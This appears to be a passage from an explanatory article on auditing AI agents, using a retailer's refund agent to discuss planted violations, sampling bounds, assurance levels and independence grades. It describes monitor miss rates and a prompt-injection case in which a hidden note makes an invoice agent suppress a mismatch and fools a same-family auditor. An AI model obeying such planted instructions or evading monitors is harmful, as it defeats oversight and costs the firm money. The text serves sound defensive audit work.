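Two lists of refunds can match even though both omit the same refunds. If the agent sometimes refunds customers in store credit, those refunds never reach the payment provider and could be missing from both lists. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record an auditor relies on should state what it was drawn from, what it excludes and why, and whether the recording finished. They cite a company that kept hashes of public web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, it had stopped reading at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A valid hash doesn't show that a record is complete, because a hash of half a page is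 still valid, as is a hash of a refund list cut off at a spreadsheet's row limit.

### Planting violations

The retailer can plant violations to find out what its monitor catches. Staff open accounts under invented names and try to get wrongful refunds from the live agent. Only two managers know which cases are planted, and they later recover the money and subtract these cases from the totals. The agent won't invent a policy on demand, so staff test for that violation by inserting false messages into the feed the monitor reads.

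Suppose they plant 50 violations of each kind. The monitor catches all 50 duplicate refunds, 10 of the empty-box claims and 4 of the invented policies. By the rule of three, catching all 50 duplicate refunds is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%. The monitor catches so few invented policies that the argument has to rely on reviewers for those.

A monitor that catches only one empty-box claim in five could still alert the firm to a spreading fraud. If its misses are independent, it would miss all 20 claims in a burst only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). But if every fraudster copied the same wording from a forum, it might miss them all.

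Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend reporting the false-alarm rate with the catch rate. At about 5,500 actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of them would raise 275 false alarms daily, and staff would soon stop reading them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also describe a verification company that tested its own tool on 60 clean cases and had no false alarms. That is a good result, but with only 60 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

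Planted violations also show whether people can intervene in time. Suppose the managers plant a burst of claims at two o'clock on a Sunday morning and nobody suspends the agent until eleven. If real fraudsters could get 20 refunds of £140 an hour, the nine-hour delay would cost £25,200, which is over the firm's £20,000 limit. The firm could pay someone to watch the agent overnight. It would be cheaper to have the payment provider block refunds above £20,000 in any 24 hours, since the usual total is about £13,000. Some honest customers would have to wait on an unusually busy day, but the cap works whether or not anyone is watching, and whatever the model's objectives are.

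### Reviewing a random sample

The firm estimates the rate of harmful actions by drawing 3,000 actions at random from the payment and chat records and having people who know fraud and consumer law judge each one. These reviewers need the delivery data and the household's other refunds, because they can't tell from a single £140 refund that it is the household's twelfth.

If they find no harmful action, the upper bound on the rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million actions could include up to 1,000 harmful ones. If all of them were wrongful refunds at the £150 limit, the firm would have lost £150,000, which is over 6% of the money it refunded.

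The bound also assumes that the reviewers notice every harmful action in the sample. The managers can check this by mixing in 50 cases that they know to be harmful. If the reviewers catch 40 of them, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 harmful actions in a million, and the firm can no longer claim that fewer than one in 1,000 actions is harmful. To make that claim, it would have to review 3,750 actions without finding a harmful one.

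Estimating a limit on the share of money refunded wrongly requires a different sample. Auditors of company accounts often pick pounds at random instead of transactions, a method called monetary-unit sampling. A £140 refund is then 14 times as likely to be picked as a £10 refund. If the firm picks 600 refunded pounds this way and none comes from a wrongful refund, it can be about 95% confident that wrongful refunds make up less than 0.5% of the money refunded.

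A sample of 600 pounds is too small to allow for even one wrongful pound. If only 0.1% of the money went on wrongful refunds, the firm would still find at least one wrongful pound about 45% of the time, and finding one raises the upper bound to 0.8%. With a sample of 1,500 pounds, it could find two and still keep the bound at about 0.42%, so at the same 0.1% rate it would pass about 80% of the time. The firm has to choose the sample size beforehand, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if it kept adding pounds until the result looked good.

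The two samples also differ in how well they detect a short burst of fraud. Suppose 400 people used the empty-box trick in one week and received £140 each. A sample of 3,000 actions would miss all 400 cases about 30% of the time, because they make up only 0.04% of a million actions. But the £56,000 those people took is over 2% of the money refunded, so a sample of 1,500 pounds would almost certainly include some of it.

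### Reasons to doubt the argument

The firm should publish the remaining defeaters with the argument and explain what it did about each:

- **The carrier's delivery data may be wrong.** The agent and the reviewers would then make the same mistake. The firm can compare some cases with parcel weights from its own warehouse.
- **Some refunds may go out as store credit.** The firm can add the store-credit ledger to the comparison, or stop the agent from issuing credit.
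- **Staff or the agent may recognise planted cases.** The firm can vary them, and check whether the monitor also caught frauds that came to light in other ways.
- **Fraudsters may find a method that nobody has planted.** The firm can't rule this out. It can accept the risk because the payment provider's cap limits the loss in any one day.
- **The model may have a hidden harmful tendency.** The cap and the account restriction limit the damage to money and private data, but not the number of false promises the agent could make before somebody noticed.

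The firm would need to repeat the checks before relying on the argument again if it changed the model, edited the agent's instructions or tools, raised the refund limit, or added a new country. It would also need to repeat them if the monitor's catch rate dropped or an unexplained gap appeared between the log and the payments.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger this. If the firm had to do 3,000 new reviews each time it corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, it would stop making such corrections. It could reasonably run its nightly checks and review a small sample after a minor edit, and repeat everything after a change of model.

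### AI Assurance Levels

The retailer's argument covers the agent but takes much about the supplier on trust. An audit of the supplier could help, depending on how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this in January 2026:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
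|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, mostly from outside, and largely trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and confirming that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in areas outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
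| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, possibly ready in early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Assumes that the company may cheat, and adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that are unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible, possibly ready in late 2027 |

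A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An AAL-3 auditor could report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A supplier that advertised "AAL-3" without stating the conclusion would invite customers to make the same mistake as the retailer's board.

Higher levels are meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might examine a supplier's best-known model while the retailer's agent runs on a cheaper variant. The parts might also be safe individually but unsafe when an agent combines them over many steps.

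Companies have tried parts of this. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduced the non-profit institute behind the proposal, which planned pilot audits but wasn't trying to become an auditor itself. In METR's pilot of February and March 2026, the four participating companies gave it their most capable internal models to test, along with the models' unedited reasoning, so the pilot went beyond public products.

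Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, was due to have six people inside the company for four months. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research has since complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. Four months inside a company would fit AAL-2, but if Apollo is right about the scope, its findings could provide little evidence about the company as a whole.

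### Grading an audit's independence

An auditor with excellent access can still repeat the audited system's mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol in September 2026 that grades who controls the auditor, which technical parts the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technical parts in common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
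| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model family and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the agent can't alter but its operator or provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records, with checkpoints held by an outside witness |
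| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate source of data | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good result only has to exploit the weakest part. The report lists all three grades, since two audits with the same overall grade can differ greatly.

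The main example is an agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, which causes the agent not to report a mismatch. An internal audit team then checks the work with a second agent from the same model family. The same instruction will probably fool the second agent, so this audit gets a 0 despite the extra team and agent.

Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If n reviewers' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent reviewers:

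n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent votes.

They also calculate that the same-family audit would report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, in the two kinds of fault it could detect at all. This figure is based on assumed values, not a test, and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary those values. The calculations also show a weakness in the grading, since an in-house team with different technology and the best evidence gets a 1 overall but reports more faults in the worst case than an audit with three 2s.

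The retailer's own review would probably get a 1 because its reviewers work for the firm, which limits the first grade to 1. Human reviewers share no AI components with the agent, so they could get a 3 for technical independence if they didn't use the agent's feed of delivery data. The payment records would probably get a 1 because they lack outside-witnessed signatures, although the retailer can't alter them. A 1 meets the protocol's provisional minimum for low-risk systems.

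So far, only the company with the web-page hashes has applied the protocol outside the paper, and it graded itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander note the irony and plan a study that inserts faults into agents and measures what auditors with different grades catch.

### Testing what documents are supposed to do

An internal audit team works for the organisation it audits but reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list the evidence that such a team could examine in each phase of an AI system's life. The useful part of their table is the test they attach to each document:

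| Document or record | Test |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find occasions when it stopped or materially changed a decision |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Saved copies of the model | Confirm that the version that passed the safety tests is the deployed one |
| Reports of attempted attacks on the model | Check that the fixes addressed the cause and not only the prompts that worked |
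| Incident reports | Confirm that each incident led to a suitable change |

A framework that has never changed a decision may be unnecessary because every decision was already sound, or people may be ignoring it. The auditor learns more from looking for a decision the framework changed than from confirming that the framework exists. The retailer could test its refund policy the same way, by asking when somebody last changed the agent because of the policy.

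Gomez and colleagues offer the table as an illustration, not a trial result. They want these audits to give reasonable assurance, as financial audits do. Some of the tests require judgement, so a checklist isn't enough. An internal team may also find it hard to tell the board that the chief executive ignored a warning.

### Cost, privacy, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

The most common objection is cost. At ten minutes per review and £30 per hour of a reviewer's time, reviewing 3,000 actions takes 500 hours and costs £15,000. A firm that refunds £2.4 million in six months can afford this. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 reviews and cost £150,000, as much as the largest loss from wrongful refunds consistent with the first sample. At that point the firm should spend the money on weighing parcels instead.

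AI reviewers would be cheaper, but the retailer would have to measure how many known harmful cases they catch and choose a model from a different family. For audits of developers, Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and involving lawyers early, but accept that the fixed costs may still be too high for small AI companies.

Privacy is a harder problem because good evidence requires firms to keep records of what customers wrote. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this conflict and recommend making only the records that an audit relies on tamper-evident, instead of keeping everything. Sampling also helps because reviewers read 3,000 actions instead of a million, and the firm can remove names first. But firms can also delete records too early. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit finding in which a company's routine deletion destroyed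 conversations that investigators needed. The proposed remedy was to keep flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so the worry is reasonable. Companies can limit the risk by letting auditors read sensitive material only on monitored computers with no internet access, or only for a limited time. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to two models' hidden reasoning but limited how much Apollo could request.

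Newer methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, might let outsiders check a claim without seeing the confidential data behind it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on these methods. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested evaluations inside secure hardware, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, most customers have to trust either the developer or its auditor.

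There may also be too few people who can do this work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists work on the audit if they disclose their shares.

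They also propose a body to accredit and inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal accreditation.

The shortage is much less serious for ordinary deployments. The retailer needs people who can recognise a fraudulent claim, read a delivery record and apply consumer law, and it probably employs most of them already. It may need outside help to connect the chat records to the log and design the samples, but a statistician and an engineer can do that in a few weeks without needing to understand how the model works.
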